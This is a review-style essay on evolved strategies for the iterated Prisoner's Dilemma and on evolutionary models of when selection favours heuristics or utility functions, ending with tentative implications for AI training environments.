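The largest study of this kind is *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017). Despite its title, the study used evolutionary algorithms and particle swarm optimisation, which moves candidate solutions through the space of possible settings towards the best ones found so far. The opponents came from Axelrod, an open-source library of strategies that includes many from the research literature.

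The researchers trained strategies in five formats:

- A *lookup table* lists one move for each combination of recent and early moves.
- A *Gambler* is a lookup table that lists probabilities of cooperating instead of fixed moves.
- A *finite state machine* is always in one of a few states. The current state and the opponent's last move determine its next move and its next state. A machine with two states can play *grim trigger*: it cooperates in the first state, switches to the second as soon as the opponent defects, and then defects for ever.
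- A *hidden Markov model* is similar, but it changes state and chooses moves by chance, with probabilities set in training.
- The neural networks received 17 numbers about the match, such as each side's last two moves and how often each had cooperated, and had a single hidden layer. Five units in that layer were enough for good results.

Particle swarms trained the Gamblers, and evolutionary algorithms trained everything else. By default, an evolutionary run had 40 candidates, kept the best 10 in each generation and lasted 500 generations. Fitness was the average score against the training opponents.

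The main tournament had 176 strategies. Each pair played 200 turns with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The players did not know how long a match would last, could not identify opponents by name and carried no memory from one match to the next. Because 53 of the strategies used chance, the researchers repeated the tournament 50,000 times.

| Rank by median score | Strategy | Average points per turn |
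|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lookup table | 2.955 |
| 2 | Hidden Markov model, 5 states | 2.954 |
| 3 | Finite state machine, 16 states | 2.952 |
| 4 | Gambler | 2.938 |
| 7 | Neural network, 5 hidden units | 2.912 |
| 12 | Desired Belief Strategy, the best human design | 2.857 |

The top eleven strategies came from training, eight from evolution and three from particle swarms. The first-place strategy scored about 20 points more than the twelfth over a 200-turn match, in which steady cooperation earns 600. Tit for tat won none of the 50,000 tournaments. Harper and colleagues conclude that complex strategies are hard for people to design but can be very effective in this game, contrary to a common belief that simple ones do best.

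The best strategies never defected first, and they quickly punished opponents that did. They also rarely outscored their opponents. The winning lookup table beat about 48 of its 175 opponents, while a strategy that always defects beat about 162 but did not make the top fifteen on points. Training measured fitness by a candidate's own score, so a 600 to 600 draw was far better than a 204 to 199 win. When the researchers instead selected strategies for their ability to take over a population, two of the resulting strategies recognised their own kind.

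Axelrod's eleven best runs produced strategies that did defect first, probably because they faced different opponents. Several strategies in the library retaliate harshly. Against grim trigger, a player who defects in the first round gets 5 points and then at most 1 in each of the other 199, for a total of at most 204, compared with 600 for mutual cooperation.

The training opponents were a subset of the strategies in the tournament, so the ranking mainly measures how well training fitted each strategy to a known set of opponents. Some opponents were *held-out partners*, which an agent meets only in testing, because most of the trained strategies had learned from an earlier version of the library that lacked Desired Belief Strategy and several others. Tables that used the opponent's first moves generally did better than those that did not. Harper and colleagues take this to mean that first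 impressions matter. When the set of opponents is fixed, the opening moves may also help because they reveal which opponents a player could be facing.

### Inside the winning table

The winning table uses the player's own last two moves, the opponent's last two, and the opponent's first two. Each of these six moves can be C or D, so the table has 2⁶ = 64 entries. The player cooperates in the first two rounds, when there isn't enough history to consult the table.

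The source code of the Axelrod library lists all 64 entries. The 16 below apply when the opponent cooperated in the first two rounds. In each pair of letters, the older move comes first.

| Own last two moves | Opponent's last two: CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | C | D | C | C |
| **CD** | D | C | C | C |
| **DC** | D | C | D | D |
| **DD** | D | C | C | C |

Suppose that the opponent is a tit-for-tat player that defects by mistake in round 3.

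| Round | Entry consulted (own, opponent's) | Table's move | Opponent's move | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | CC, CC | C | D (mistake) | 0, 5 |
| 4 | CC, CD | D | C | 5, 0 |
| 5 | CD, DC | C | D | 0, 5 |
| 6 | DC, CD | C | C | 3, 3 |
| 7 | CC, DC | C | C | 3, 3 |

The table defects once in response to the mistake, then cooperates while the opponent retaliates, and both players are cooperating again by round 6. Two tit-for-tat players would have kept taking turns defecting. Against an opponent that always defects, the opening moves differ, so the table uses a different group of entries and defects from round 3 onwards.

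An opponent that always cooperates, except for one mistaken defection in round 3, fares much worse. Rounds 3 and 4 go as before, but in round 5 this opponent cooperates instead of retaliating. The next entry is therefore "DC, CC", and the table defects. It also defects on the entries that follow, which are "CD, CC" and then "DD, CC" for the rest of the match. In a 200-round match, the opponent scores 14 points and the table scores 989. Without the mistake, each would have scored 600.

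A summary such as "never defects first and punishes quickly" is accurate but would not lead anyone to expect this behavior. The behavior does agree with the remark by Harper and colleagues that the top strategies can exploit weaker ones that attempt to defect. The player's moves can fairly be described as testing whether an opponent will retaliate and exploiting those that won't. But the player chooses each move by using a rule to look up one of 64 letters, with no concept of an opponent's character and no forecast of what exploitation would earn.

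The payoffs influenced which tables survived training, but no entry in the finished table records them. If the rules changed so that mutual defection earned 3 points and mutual cooperation 1, the table would still produce the same moves. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, the base optimizer did all the searching, as the designer did for the bottle cap.

Some entries in the table are never used in matches without mistakes. In the part printed above, the player always cooperates after a round in which both sides defected. If both sides defect in one round, the player therefore never defects in the next, so the last two entries in the bottom row have no effect. Selection could not have favoured C or D there unless training included some mistakes. These entries are clear examples of the untested letters that Axelrod described.

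### Noise and the traces of training

Harper and colleagues also ran a tournament in which every move had a 5 per cent chance of flipping, which gives each player about ten accidental moves in a match. Desired Belief Strategy, a human-designed strategy that analyses its opponent during play and allows for mistakes, came first with 2.573 points per turn. Two evolved strategies trained with noise came second and third. The lookup table that had won without noise was not in the top fifteen.

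Harper and colleagues find this unsurprising, since a table that looks back two rounds has to use the same few entries for retaliations, apologies and probing defections, and noise interferes with all of them. According to the printed entries, if two copies of the winning table are cooperating and one defects by mistake, both defect in the next round. They then alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection until another mistake breaks the pattern. They average 2 points a round, less than the 2.5 that two tit-for-tat players average after a mistake. The same table recovered from a tit-for-tat player's mistake within three rounds, so how well it recovers from mistakes depends a lot on its partner.

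The researchers trained three of the formats (finite state machine, neural network and Gambler) both with and without noise, keeping the size the same. For the machine and the network, with Desired Belief Strategy for comparison, the average points per turn were:

| Strategy | Tournament without noise | Tournament with 5% noise |
|---|---|---|
| 16-state machine trained without noise | 2.952 | 2.375 |
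| 16-state machine trained with noise | 2.919 | 2.515 |
| Neural network trained without noise | 2.912 | 2.410 |
| Neural network trained with noise | 2.864 | 2.534 |
| Desired Belief Strategy | 2.857 | 2.573 |

Training with noise made both the machine and the network do slightly worse in the quiet tournament and better, by a larger margin, in the noisy one. The Gambler trained without noise came fourth in the quiet tournament and missed the top fifteen in the noisy one. The Gambler trained with noise missed the top fifteen in the quiet tournament and came eleventh in the noisy one. The two machines have the same sixteen states but connect them differently. No connections lead to two of the sixteen states, so those states don't affect play, and there was no selection pressure to remove them or put them to use.

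Desired Belief Strategy took about six times as long to run as the noise-trained machine, and with its default settings it did not win tournaments with 1 per cent noise. But of the strategies compared, it comes closest to reasoning about its opponent, and it rose from twelfth place to first when noise made moves an unreliable guide to the opponent's strategy.

### Weights on several cues

A lookup table treats every history as a separate case. Cardoso, Gracia-Lázaro and Moreno (2020), in *Dynamics of heuristics selection for cooperative behavior*, thought this unrealistic as a model of human or animal intuition and evolved agents that weigh several cues at once. Each agent inherits a constant and a set of weights, all whole numbers from −128 to 127. In the version that remembers one round, the weights apply to four facts about the neighbour it is about to play:

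- whether the neighbour cooperated with the agent in the last round (1 or 0);
- the fraction of its other partners with whom the neighbour cooperated;
- the payoff the neighbour received;
- whether the neighbour defected against the agent (1 or 0).

The agent multiplies each cue by its weight, adds the constant, and converts the total *x* into a probability of cooperating:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.05x))

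A total of 0 gives a probability of one half, 100 gives almost 1, and −100 gives almost 0.

In an invented example, an agent has a constant of 40 and weights of 60, 30, −20 and −120. If a neighbour cooperated with everyone and earned 0.6, the total is 40 + 60 + 30 − 12 = 118, and the agent cooperates with a probability above 99 per cent. If the neighbour defected against everyone and earned 1, the total is 40 − 20 − 120 = −100, and the probability of cooperation is below 1 per cent. With a stranger, only the constant counts, so the probability of cooperation is 88 per cent.

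The simulations had 1,024 agents, each with four neighbours, and ran for 500,000 generations of 100 rounds each. After each generation, each site was filled with a copy of its occupant or of one of the occupant's neighbours, and agents with higher scores were more likely to be copied. With no memory and no mutation, agents could base their moves only on the constant, and the population soon defected completely. With memory and a low mutation rate, most moves were cooperative. When every newborn agent carried a mutation, cooperation largely disappeared.

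In the cooperative populations, the constant and the weights on both kinds of past cooperation were mostly positive, and the weight on having been defected against was strongly negative. These agents would probably cooperate with a stranger even in a single meeting, although defection always scores higher there. Their rule evolved among neighbours who met a hundred times, and it has no input that distinguishes a single meeting from the first of many.

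The weight on the neighbour's payoff was mildly negative. Cardoso and colleagues suggest that this is because only defectors earn the highest payoffs, so a high payoff is a sign that the neighbour has been defecting. The agent uses the payoff as evidence about the past and does not compare what its neighbour would earn after each move the agent could make. An observer who saw only the choices might instead call this envy and write down an as-if utility function in which other agents' gains count as losses.

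In a second version, agents could also use their genetic similarity to a neighbour. The level of cooperation hardly changed, but the evolved weights changed considerably, and similarity became the main basis for cooperating. Populations with nearly the same rate of cooperation can therefore follow different rules, and they should respond differently to a change in only one of the cues, such as the arrival of unrelated neighbours.

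### Machines that evolve against each other

Selection can fit a strategy to its opponents when they are fixed, as in the main experiments by Axelrod and by Harper and colleagues. Kuan and Salecha (2020), in *Emergence and Stability of Self-Evolved Cooperative Strategies using Stochastic Machines*, instead evolved populations of twenty finite state machines that played each other. The machines changed state by chance, and each machine's fitness was its total score against the other nineteen. Mutation made small random changes to the machines' probabilities.

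Kuan and Salecha ran thirty simulations for each of several selection rules. Cooperation emerged consistently when only the highest scorers survived, but it did not take over when survivors were chosen at random.

In one cooperative run, machines that mixed cooperation with occasional defection did well at first. Less forgiving machines then spread because they lost less to the exploiters, and mutual defection became more common. By about generation 65, practically no machine would return to cooperation after a single defection. Machines no longer gained by exploiting such partners, so they gradually stopped defecting first. By about generation 110, the population had settled on grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until its partner defects and then defects permanently. Most other cooperative simulations ended the same way.

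Under these conditions, a population of grim-trigger players is very hard to tell from a population of tit-for-tat players. Both cooperate in every round, and Kuan and Salecha's measure for comparing machines would not distinguish them. After a mistake, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting, while two grim-trigger players soon defect permanently.

Selection can also fail to preserve behaviour that rarely makes a difference. In *The Genetic Algorithm, the Evolution of Cooperation, and "Niceness" in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Hourigan and Eck evolved machines in a similar way and found that the habit of never defecting first was unstable without selective pressure to maintain it.

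Kuan and Salecha also tried other games, including one they call Battle, where two players do well only if they choose opposite actions. After a round in which both had defected, the evolved machines cooperated with a probability of 63 per cent. Two such machines make opposite choices about 47 per cent of the time (2 × 0.63 × 0.37 ≈ 0.47), close to the maximum of 50 per cent for two players who choose independently with the same probability. A game theorist would calculate the probability of cooperating from the payoffs, but here random changes and selection produced a workable value, which is all the machine stores.

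### How much does the format decide?

Lookup tables and simple finite state machines evolved into heuristics in these experiments because they could not have become anything else, so their evolution is no evidence that selection prefers heuristics to utility functions. Both map situations to actions by construction. Neither receives the payoffs as an input or has a step that compares the results of two moves. Selection therefore could not produce an explicit utility function in either the five-letter string or a 64-letter one.

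The format also affects which heuristic emerges. When Harper and colleagues limited a lookup table's memory to the last round, training produced grim trigger (CCDDD in the five-letter notation). With two rounds of memory and the opponent's opening moves, it produced the table that recovers from a tit-for-tat player's mistake. In the model by Cardoso and colleagues, agents with no memory could not reciprocate. A researcher who finds that an evolved agent is unforgiving should check whether its format allowed forgiveness.

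The neural networks are a less clear case. Their inputs are past moves and counts, not payoffs, and their single hidden layer of five units is too small for anything like a search through future rounds. But the layer might be large enough to hold a crude estimate, learned from training scores, of how much better cooperating is than defecting. Harper and colleagues report how the networks performed but not how their weights produce a move, so their results do not rule this out. Cardoso and colleagues' agents are easier to judge because each weight applies to a cue with a known meaning.

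Different formats evolved similar behaviour. The best lookup table, hidden Markov model and finite state machine finished within 0.003 points of each other, and all three avoided defecting first and retaliated quickly. Evolution also rediscovered Winner12, a lookup table other researchers had already published, in fewer than ten generations. The shared behaviour probably reflects the payoffs and the opponents. If so, an observer who knows the training opponents can predict the general character of an evolved player, but not the details that left one exploited partner with 14 points.

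Other formats allow more than a list of replies. *Exploiting Evolutionary Modeling to Prevail in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Tournaments*, by Gaudesi, Piccolo and colleagues, describes a player that builds a model of its current opponent from scratch and refines it with an evolutionary algorithm during the match. Evolution is part of this player's own reasoning, but people designed it that way, so it shows that such players are possible, not that selection would produce one. The Axelrod library's *Strategy index* now also includes a player that trained by playing against itself and analyses the game with an attention mechanism, a component of modern language models. A network of this kind may have room for more than a list of replies, but nobody can read its strategy from its weights as one reads a 64-letter table.

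Comparing the evolved rules with Desired Belief Strategy is the closest these studies come to testing fixed rules against a procedure that models its opponent. The evolved rules won without noise and lost at 5 per cent noise. The comparison is uneven because the evolved rules had trained on many of the tournament's opponents, while Desired Belief Strategy, a human design, had not. A fairer experiment, which none of these studies ran, would put both kinds of player into one population, let mutation turn one into the other, and penalise players for computing time.

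## When does selection favour heuristics over a utility function?

*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* (DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, 2022) compares rule-followers with utility maximisers in a mathematical model, without training any agents. The players share one population and play simple two-player games. Some always take the same action, others maximise a utility function, and the model penalises both kinds for the complexity of their decision procedures. Selection favours fixed actions when the players face a single game. It can favour a utility function when they face several games, if the penalty for storing a separate action for each one is large enough. Both results build on an older economic theory in which every player has a utility function and selection determines which one.

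### The evolution of preferences

In standard evolutionary game theory, players inherit their actions. In the *indirect evolutionary approach*, which economists began to develop in the late 1980s, players inherit preferences and choose their own actions. Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, traces this work to Robert Frank in 1987 and to Güth and Yaari in 1992. A player picks the action that maximises its inherited utility function, but its number of offspring depends on the game's material payoffs. Selection acts on actions only through preferences, so the evolved utility function can differ from fitness.

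A much-used example comes from a 1998 paper by Helmut Bester and Werner Güth. In the *externality game*, two players simultaneously choose how much effort to make. If player *i* chooses a_i and its partner *j* chooses a_j, player *i* receives

u_i = a_i(κa_j + m − a_i)

The positive constant *m* is the basic return on effort, and the −a_i inside the brackets makes each further unit of effort less worthwhile. κ (kappa) measures how the partner's effort changes the return on one's own. It is positive in teamwork, where each player's effort makes the other's more productive, and negative when two people fish in the same lake, because each leaves fewer fish for the other.

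Each player also inherits a weight α, which determines how much it values its partner's payoff. It maximises

V_i = u_i + αu_j

A player with α = 0 is selfish, one with a positive α is altruistic, and one with a negative α is spiteful. Altruism and spite are *other-regarding preferences*, which depend on another agent's payoff.

To find a player's best action, hold the partner's action fixed and increase a_i until V_i stops rising. The slope of V_i is κa_j + m − 2a_i + ακa_j, and it reaches zero when

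a_i = m/2 + κ(1 + α)a_j/2

If both players have the same α, they choose the same action. Setting a_i = a_j = a gives

a = m/(2 − κ(1 + α))

This is a Nash equilibrium for the players' own utility functions, although their material payoffs may give them a reason to deviate.

To see which α can last, suppose that everyone has the same weight and that players can see each other's preferences. If a newcomer's preference leads it to work a little harder, its partner adjusts. According to the formula for a_i, each extra unit of the newcomer's effort changes the partner's effort by κ(1 + α)/2. This response is worth κa times that amount to the newcomer in material payoff. Concern for the partner, meanwhile, adds ακa to the value that a player places on an extra unit of its own effort. If the two amounts are equal, the player's concern leads it to the effort that maximises its own material payoff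 once the partner has responded. No other weight then does better. The condition is α = κ(1 + α)/2, which gives

α = κ/(2 − κ)

Bester and Güth considered only weights from 0 to 1. In 2000, Friedel Bolle and Alex Possajennikov extended the analysis to negative weights, which represent spite. Possajennikov also showed that this α is the only evolutionarily stable one when all players maximise utility functions of this form. The table gives two examples with *m* = 1.

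| | κ = 0.5 (teamwork) | κ = −0.5 (shared lake) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable α | 1/3 | −0.2 |
| Action, two selfish players | 0.667 | 0.400 |
| Action, two players with the stable α | 0.750 | 0.417 |
| Payoff each, two selfish players | 0.444 | 0.160 |
| Payoff each, two players with the stable α | 0.469 | 0.156 |
| Payoff each, two players with α = 1 | 0.500 | 0.167 |

In the teamwork game, for example, the stable α gives an action of 1/(2 − 0.5 × 4/3) = 0.75. Each player then receives 0.75 × (0.375 + 1 − 0.75), or about 0.469. Compared with selfish play, selection makes both players better off in this game but worse off in the lake game. In both games, they do less well than two players who value each other's payoff as much as their own.

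### Why a visible preference pays

Suppose one altruist with α = 1/3 enters a selfish population in the teamwork game. Its selfish partner sees that the altruist will work hard. This makes the partner's own effort more productive, so the partner raises it from 0.667 to 0.682. The altruist chooses an effort of 0.727 and earns a payoff of 0.446, and its partner earns 0.465. But while altruists are rare, selfish players rarely meet one, so their average payoff is close to the 0.444 they earn from each other. The altruist therefore has higher fitness than the average selfish player, and its preference spreads.

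The partner would stay at 0.667 if it couldn't see the altruist's preference. The altruist would then choose 0.722 and receive 0.441, less than a selfish player would. Altruism benefits the altruist in this game only because it changes what the partner does.

Spite can be advantageous for the same reason. Alger gives the example of a lake with κ = −0.5 and *m* = 10. Two selfish fishers each make an effort of 4 and receive 16. A spiteful newcomer with α = −0.5 makes an effort of about 4.52, and its selfish partner cuts back to 3.87 because the extra fishing lowers the partner's return. The newcomer receives slightly more than 16, while the partner receives slightly less than 15. Two such spiteful players who meet receive only about 14.8 each. Spite of this strength can therefore invade a selfish population, although it is stronger than the stable weight of −0.2.

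Economists call such a preference a *commitment*. It ties the player to more effort than would serve its material interest if the partner's effort stayed the same, and the partner then adjusts. Alger and Jörgen Weibull showed that the link between game and preference extends beyond this example to a broad class of games with observable preferences and random meetings. In these games, the stable weight is positive if one player's effort raises the return on the other's, and negative if it lowers that return.

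The results in this section all depend on players being able to see each other's preferences. Alger reviews proofs that selection favours selfish preferences when preferences are hidden and players meet at random. Samuelson (2004), in *Recent Developments in Evolution and Economics*, explains that players with different hidden preferences face the same mix of partner actions, so those who act as a selfish player would get the best material payoff. *Smart Transformations* (2015) quotes Robson and Samuelson's later verdict that the approach with unobservable preferences "leads to no new results".

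Visible preferences can also be faked. Samuelson points out that a mutant could do better by displaying the population's usual preference while maximising its own payoff. A full model would have to let both preferences and their signals evolve, and he regards the results of such models as an open problem.

### Players that ignore their partner's preference

The models of Bester, Güth and Possajennikov also assume that every player adapts to its partner. DiGiovanni and colleagues drop this assumption by including *behavioural* strategies, which take one fixed action whoever the partner is. Their *rational* strategies have an explicit utility function, u_i + αu_j, and choose the best response to the partner. All players know their partner's α or fixed action before they move.

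A fixed action is about as simple as a heuristic can be, and it makes commitment by the other player useless. In the lake game with *m* = 1, a spiteful newcomer with α = −0.2 receives 0.1607 against a selfish maximizer, slightly more than the 0.16 that selfish players receive from each other. Against a player that always chooses 0.4, the newcomer receives only 0.1596, because its partner doesn't lower its choice in response. Spite therefore can't invade a population of such players. Altruism can't invade the corresponding population in the teamwork game, where everyone always chooses 0.667, because the partner doesn't raise its effort in return.

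DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that no strategy is evolutionarily stable when both kinds of player are allowed and complexity isn't penalized. Some strategies are still *neutrally stable*. This means that no rare newcomer scores higher against the strategy than the strategy scores against itself, and that a newcomer that ties scores no higher against its own kind than the strategy scores against the newcomer. In the teamwork game, one such strategy is to always choose 0.667, which two selfish players would each choose, and another is to be a maximizer with α = 1/3.

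Neither of these strategies can remove an imitator. Among altruistic maximizers, a player that always chooses 0.75 scores the same as they do, so it can become more common by drift, just as unconditional cooperators can among tit-for-tat players. If these fixed players become common enough, a selfish maximizer can exploit them. It chooses 0.6875 against a fixed 0.75 and receives about 0.473, while the fixed players receive 0.469 from each other.

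An observer who saw only this game could not tell selfish maximizers from players that always choose 0.667, because the same as-if utility function fits both.

### One game: any cost of reasoning favours the fixed action

Calculating a best response takes more work than repeating an action. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty, ε_R, from the fitness of every maximizer. They prove that with any penalty above zero, however small, the only evolutionarily stable strategy is to always take the selfish equilibrium action. The proof covers symmetric two-player games in which each pair of utility functions has one equilibrium and each action has one best response, including the externality game.

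The proof has two parts. If everyone always takes the selfish equilibrium action, no other action earns more against it, so a maximizer can at best match the residents' payoff before losing ε_R. If everyone is a maximizer, a newcomer that always takes the action the residents take with each other gets the same payoff without losing ε_R, because they respond to it as they respond to one another.

A tiny fitness advantage can lead to a much larger loss. Suppose ε_R is 0.00001 and the teamwork population consists of maximizers with α = 1/3. Players that always choose 0.75 have a fitness advantage of 0.00001 and can spread. But a population of such players isn't stable either, since anyone who works a little less does better against them. The only stable outcome is a fixed action of 0.667, where everyone receives 0.444, down from 0.469 among the maximizers.

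DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the same penalties also stop a more elaborate strategy, the "secret handshake", from invading. This strategy copies the residents when it meets them but plays efficiently with its own kind.

### Several games: one utility function can replace many rules

A fixed action that suits one game may do badly in another, so DiGiovanni and colleagues also let players face a set of games. They apply a penalty of ε_P for each parameter that selection has to set. A fixed-action player incurs this penalty for each different action it stores. A maximizer uses the same α in all the games, so it incurs ε_P once, plus a penalty of ε_R for the ability to reason. With ten games that need ten different actions, the total penalty is 10ε_P for the fixed-action player and ε_R + ε_P for the maximizer.

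For the maximizer to have an advantage with only two games, ε_P has to be much larger than ε_R, because a fixed-action player can commit to a different action in each game, while the maximizer has to use one α for both. If both kinds of player took the same actions, ε_P would only have to be greater than ε_R. Suppose players divide their time equally between the teamwork game and the lake game. The stability condition for this mix gives a single α of about 0.15. A newcomer with two well-chosen fixed actions would then receive about 0.0014 more per game than the maximizers, before complexity penalties. The maximizers can keep it out only if the penalty for the extra stored action is larger than that.

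DiGiovanni and colleagues have no proof for several games, so they simulate two of them. Each simulation starts with ten players, drawn at random from the two kinds, and runs for 30 rounds. In each round, most players switch to the best response to a randomly chosen member of the population. At first, each player has a 1 per cent chance of switching to a random strategy instead, and this chance shrinks to zero after about 20 rounds. The reasoning cost ε_R is always 0.00001.

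In one set of simulations, the players spent half their time in a game with almost no externality (κ = 0.001) and half in a second game, where κ varied from −0.9 to 0.9. With ε_P at 0.001, maximizers took over in almost every case. Their α had the same sign as the second game's externality when that externality was strong, and stayed close to zero when the second game's κ was between −0.1 and 0.1. At κ = −0.01, the games were so similar that players with one fixed action for both took over.

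How often each game came up also mattered. When one game was played only 0.005 per cent of the time, the population again settled on one fixed action. An equal mix of κ = 0.5 and κ = −0.5 produced altruism, not selfishness, probably because players make more effort when κ is positive, which gives the teamwork game more influence on their average score. When a game with κ = −0.75 was mixed with one with κ = 0.05, the population became spiteful even if the κ = −0.75 game was rare. Once that game's share passed about 10 per cent, making it more common hardly changed α.

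Further simulations used equal and unequal mixes of games with κ = 0.5 and κ = −0.5, and raised ε_P, the penalty for stored actions, in small steps from zero. With no penalty, most populations played the selfish equilibrium in each game. At intermediate penalties, they alternated between selfish maximizers and fixed actions that exploited them. A penalty of 0.0015 was enough for other-regarding maximizers to take over in every mix. Total payoffs were then at their highest as long as no more than 70 per cent of the games had negative externalities, but were close to their lowest at 90 per cent.

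### How far the simulations can be trusted

DiGiovanni and colleagues set ε_P to roughly the smallest value at which maximizers almost always won. Their simulations can therefore show which preferences win once maximizers have the advantage, but not whether real agents face penalties large enough to give maximizers that advantage.

The values used for ε_P are 100 to 200 times ε_R, which DiGiovanni and colleagues admit may look unrealistic. They argue that a player has to develop its reasoning ability only once, but has to learn a heuristic for each new situation and recognise when to use it. The penalty also looks less extreme next to the payoffs, since the maximizers average about 0.31 per game in the equal mix and 0.0015 is about 0.5 per cent of that. Nobody has measured either penalty in an animal or an artificial agent well enough to show which ratio is realistic.

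The simulations also use an unusual selection process, in which players jump straight to the best response instead of inheriting small random changes. DiGiovanni and colleagues say this fits learning during a lifetime better than genetic inheritance. In a training run that relied on mutation, a working maximizer would have to arise before selection could favour it, and the model leaves out that difficulty.

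DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that players can see each other's preferences. They defend this with earlier proofs that, under certain conditions, players who meet repeatedly and update their beliefs correctly come to know each other's utility functions. They accept that the assumption is substantial, because players often gain by misleading others about what they want.

The model is also limited because its only heuristics are fixed actions, one for each game. An agent could follow a more general rule without having a utility function. For example, biologists study *negotiation rules*, in which a player repeatedly adjusts its effort to its partner's last effort. Alger shows that an altruist's best response in the externality game has exactly this form. In the teamwork game with α = 1/3, the rule is "choose 0.5 plus a third of the partner's effort". A player following this rule makes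 the same moves as the altruist without ranking outcomes.

If the game changed so that κ was 0.2 instead of 0.5, the altruist would add only about 0.13 times the partner's effort, while the rule-follower would still add a third of it. But a slightly longer rule that took κ as an input would match the altruist in every version of the externality game. DiGiovanni and colleagues don't include such rules among the competitors, so they show only that a utility function can beat a list of separate actions.

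An older model by Samuelson suggests that penalising complexity can also favour a shared rule. His players are finite state machines, and each state they use reduces their payoff. They face two bargaining games and a contest that represents everything else they need to think about. One bargaining game is the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. Rejection leaves both with nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so the proposer should offer very little. But players need extra states to treat this game separately from ordinary bargaining. They can save these states by using one rule for both games, and they may then reject low offers even though they lose money by doing so.

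People reject low offers, and a common explanation is that their utility functions include a dislike of inequality. Samuelson notes that this dislike should also lead them to reject similarly unequal outcomes in the best-shot game, but that the evidence suggests they don't. This pattern fits a rule borrowed from familiar bargaining better than a general preference for equality, although it doesn't prove that people follow such a rule.

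### Local information that selection cannot supply

The economist Arthur Robson gives a different reason for utility functions to evolve, which concerns situations too new for selection to have produced an action. DiGiovanni and colleagues' players, by contrast, know every game they will face, and a utility function saves them from having to store actions.

Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, illustrate the choice between heuristics and a utility function with an animal that has to decide which foods to look for and where. If the chance of finding each food at each location stayed the same for many generations, selection could build in the right choice directly. If these chances change faster than that, only the living animal can know where food is now, but it still can't learn from its own short life how a balanced diet affects its number of offspring.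 It then does best to inherit a utility function that ranks combinations of foods, and to use its own knowledge to get the best combination available. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, likewise separate inherited knowledge that food is good from local knowledge of where it is.

Robson and Robalino use an example to show why such an animal should value food and not simply offspring. Option A produces one offspring with a probability of 1/3 and two with a probability of 2/3, and option B reverses these probabilities. An animal that tries each option once and then commits to the one that produced more, tossing a coin if they tie, chooses A only two times out of three and can expect about 1.56 offspring from the option it commits to. An animal with an inherited preference for A always chooses correctly and can expect 1.67, because its preference reflects the experience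 of many ancestors rather than two trials.

Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, compares this with the chess computer Deep Blue. The program could search only a limited number of moves ahead, so it scored the positions it reached by which pieces were left and where they stood. Such scores can come from statistics on many complete games. They provide an intermediate goal long before a win is close enough for the program's search to find.

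In a footnote, Robson also makes an argument about storage that resembles the charge ε_P. Suppose an animal has to choose between two items at a time from a set of *N*. It could store the right choice for every pair, which takes N(N − 1)/2 entries, or store one utility for each item and compare them. Ten items make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Storing utilities therefore saves much more space as *N* grows, although making the comparisons also takes resources.

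Robson's formal result supports weaker conclusions about an agent's internal workings than these examples suggest. In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, also from 2001, he studies animals that choose repeatedly between two options with unknown results. A simple rule of thumb that uses the right utility function, with no beliefs about probabilities, leads to the best possible outcome. Conversely, any rule that does as well for every possible pair of options must implicitly contain the same utility function, but only in the as-if sense that an observer could infer it from the animal's choices. Robson and Robalino separately argue that brains represent utility explicitly, as measurable neural activity that drives choice, but their evidence comes from neuroscience and doesn't necessarily apply to an evolved program.

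Heuristics can also use local information. As an example of animals using rules of thumb, Robson describes a 1978 experiment in which great tits chose between two feeding places with unknown chances of success. The birds gave up some food early on to find out which place was better, and came within 5 per cent of the theoretical maximum. A new situation therefore favours an agent that can learn. Such an agent needs some measure of success, but it may not need to forecast and compare the outcomes of its actions. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects more broadly that Robson overlooks relevant ideas from other evolutionary theories, which lead to a somewhat different picture of human behaviour.

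### Agents that combine a utility function with built-in biases

Selection doesn't have to choose between a pure heuristic and a pure utility function. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, model an agent that can accept or reject an option, such as a chance to eat. It forms an estimate δ of how much accepting would raise its probability of success, meaning survival and reproduction. Success has a utility of 1, and the act of accepting has a utility of its own, *y*. The agent accepts if

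y + δ > 0

If the agent processed its information perfectly, the best value of *y* would be zero, and it would value only success. Samuelson and Swinkels show that some other value almost always does better if the agent makes systematic errors. With *y* = 0.1, for instance, the agent eats unless it believes that eating lowers its chance of success by at least ten percentage points. This bias could be useful if the agent's ancestors lived through famines that it knows nothing about.

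The size of *y* determines how much the agent's own judgement matters. Since δ is a difference between two probabilities, it can't be lower than −1. An agent with a *y* greater than 1 therefore always accepts, regardless of its beliefs, just as a fixed-action player would. When *y* is between 0 and 1, the agent partly maximizes and partly follows habit. Samuelson and Swinkels add that the problem would be trivial if the true probabilities never changed, because selection would only have to reward the right action.

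Biases are easier to evolve than knowledge. Selection can slightly increase or decrease an animal's taste for carrots and keep whichever version does best. Building in an understanding of vitamin A and its effects on health would require many more coordinated changes. An evolved agent may therefore include many things in its utility function that its designers never scored.

### What this implies for training environments

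None of these models describes AI training, so applying them to it is an inference. DiGiovanni and colleagues point out that developers often penalise complexity when they train agents by reinforcement learning, and that neural networks may be biased towards simple functions even without such a penalty. Agents trained together might therefore develop other-regarding preferences, to the extent that their tasks meet the model's assumptions.

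A narrow training environment, with one game and little change in its payoffs, should favour stored replies. Reasoning gives the agent no advantage there, and selection will work against it if the added complexity lowers the score. If complexity doesn't affect the score, the outcome depends on chance and on which procedure the search finds first. The search would probably find heuristics first in many cases, because they usually take fewer coordinated changes.

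Variety should help a utility function only if the games require different actions and each game comes up often enough to affect the score. A thousand versions of nearly the same game are still a narrow environment, as the simulations with κ = 0.001 and κ = −0.01 illustrate. The agent also needs information about the payoffs and a format that can encode a maximizer, which Axelrod's strings of letters could not do.

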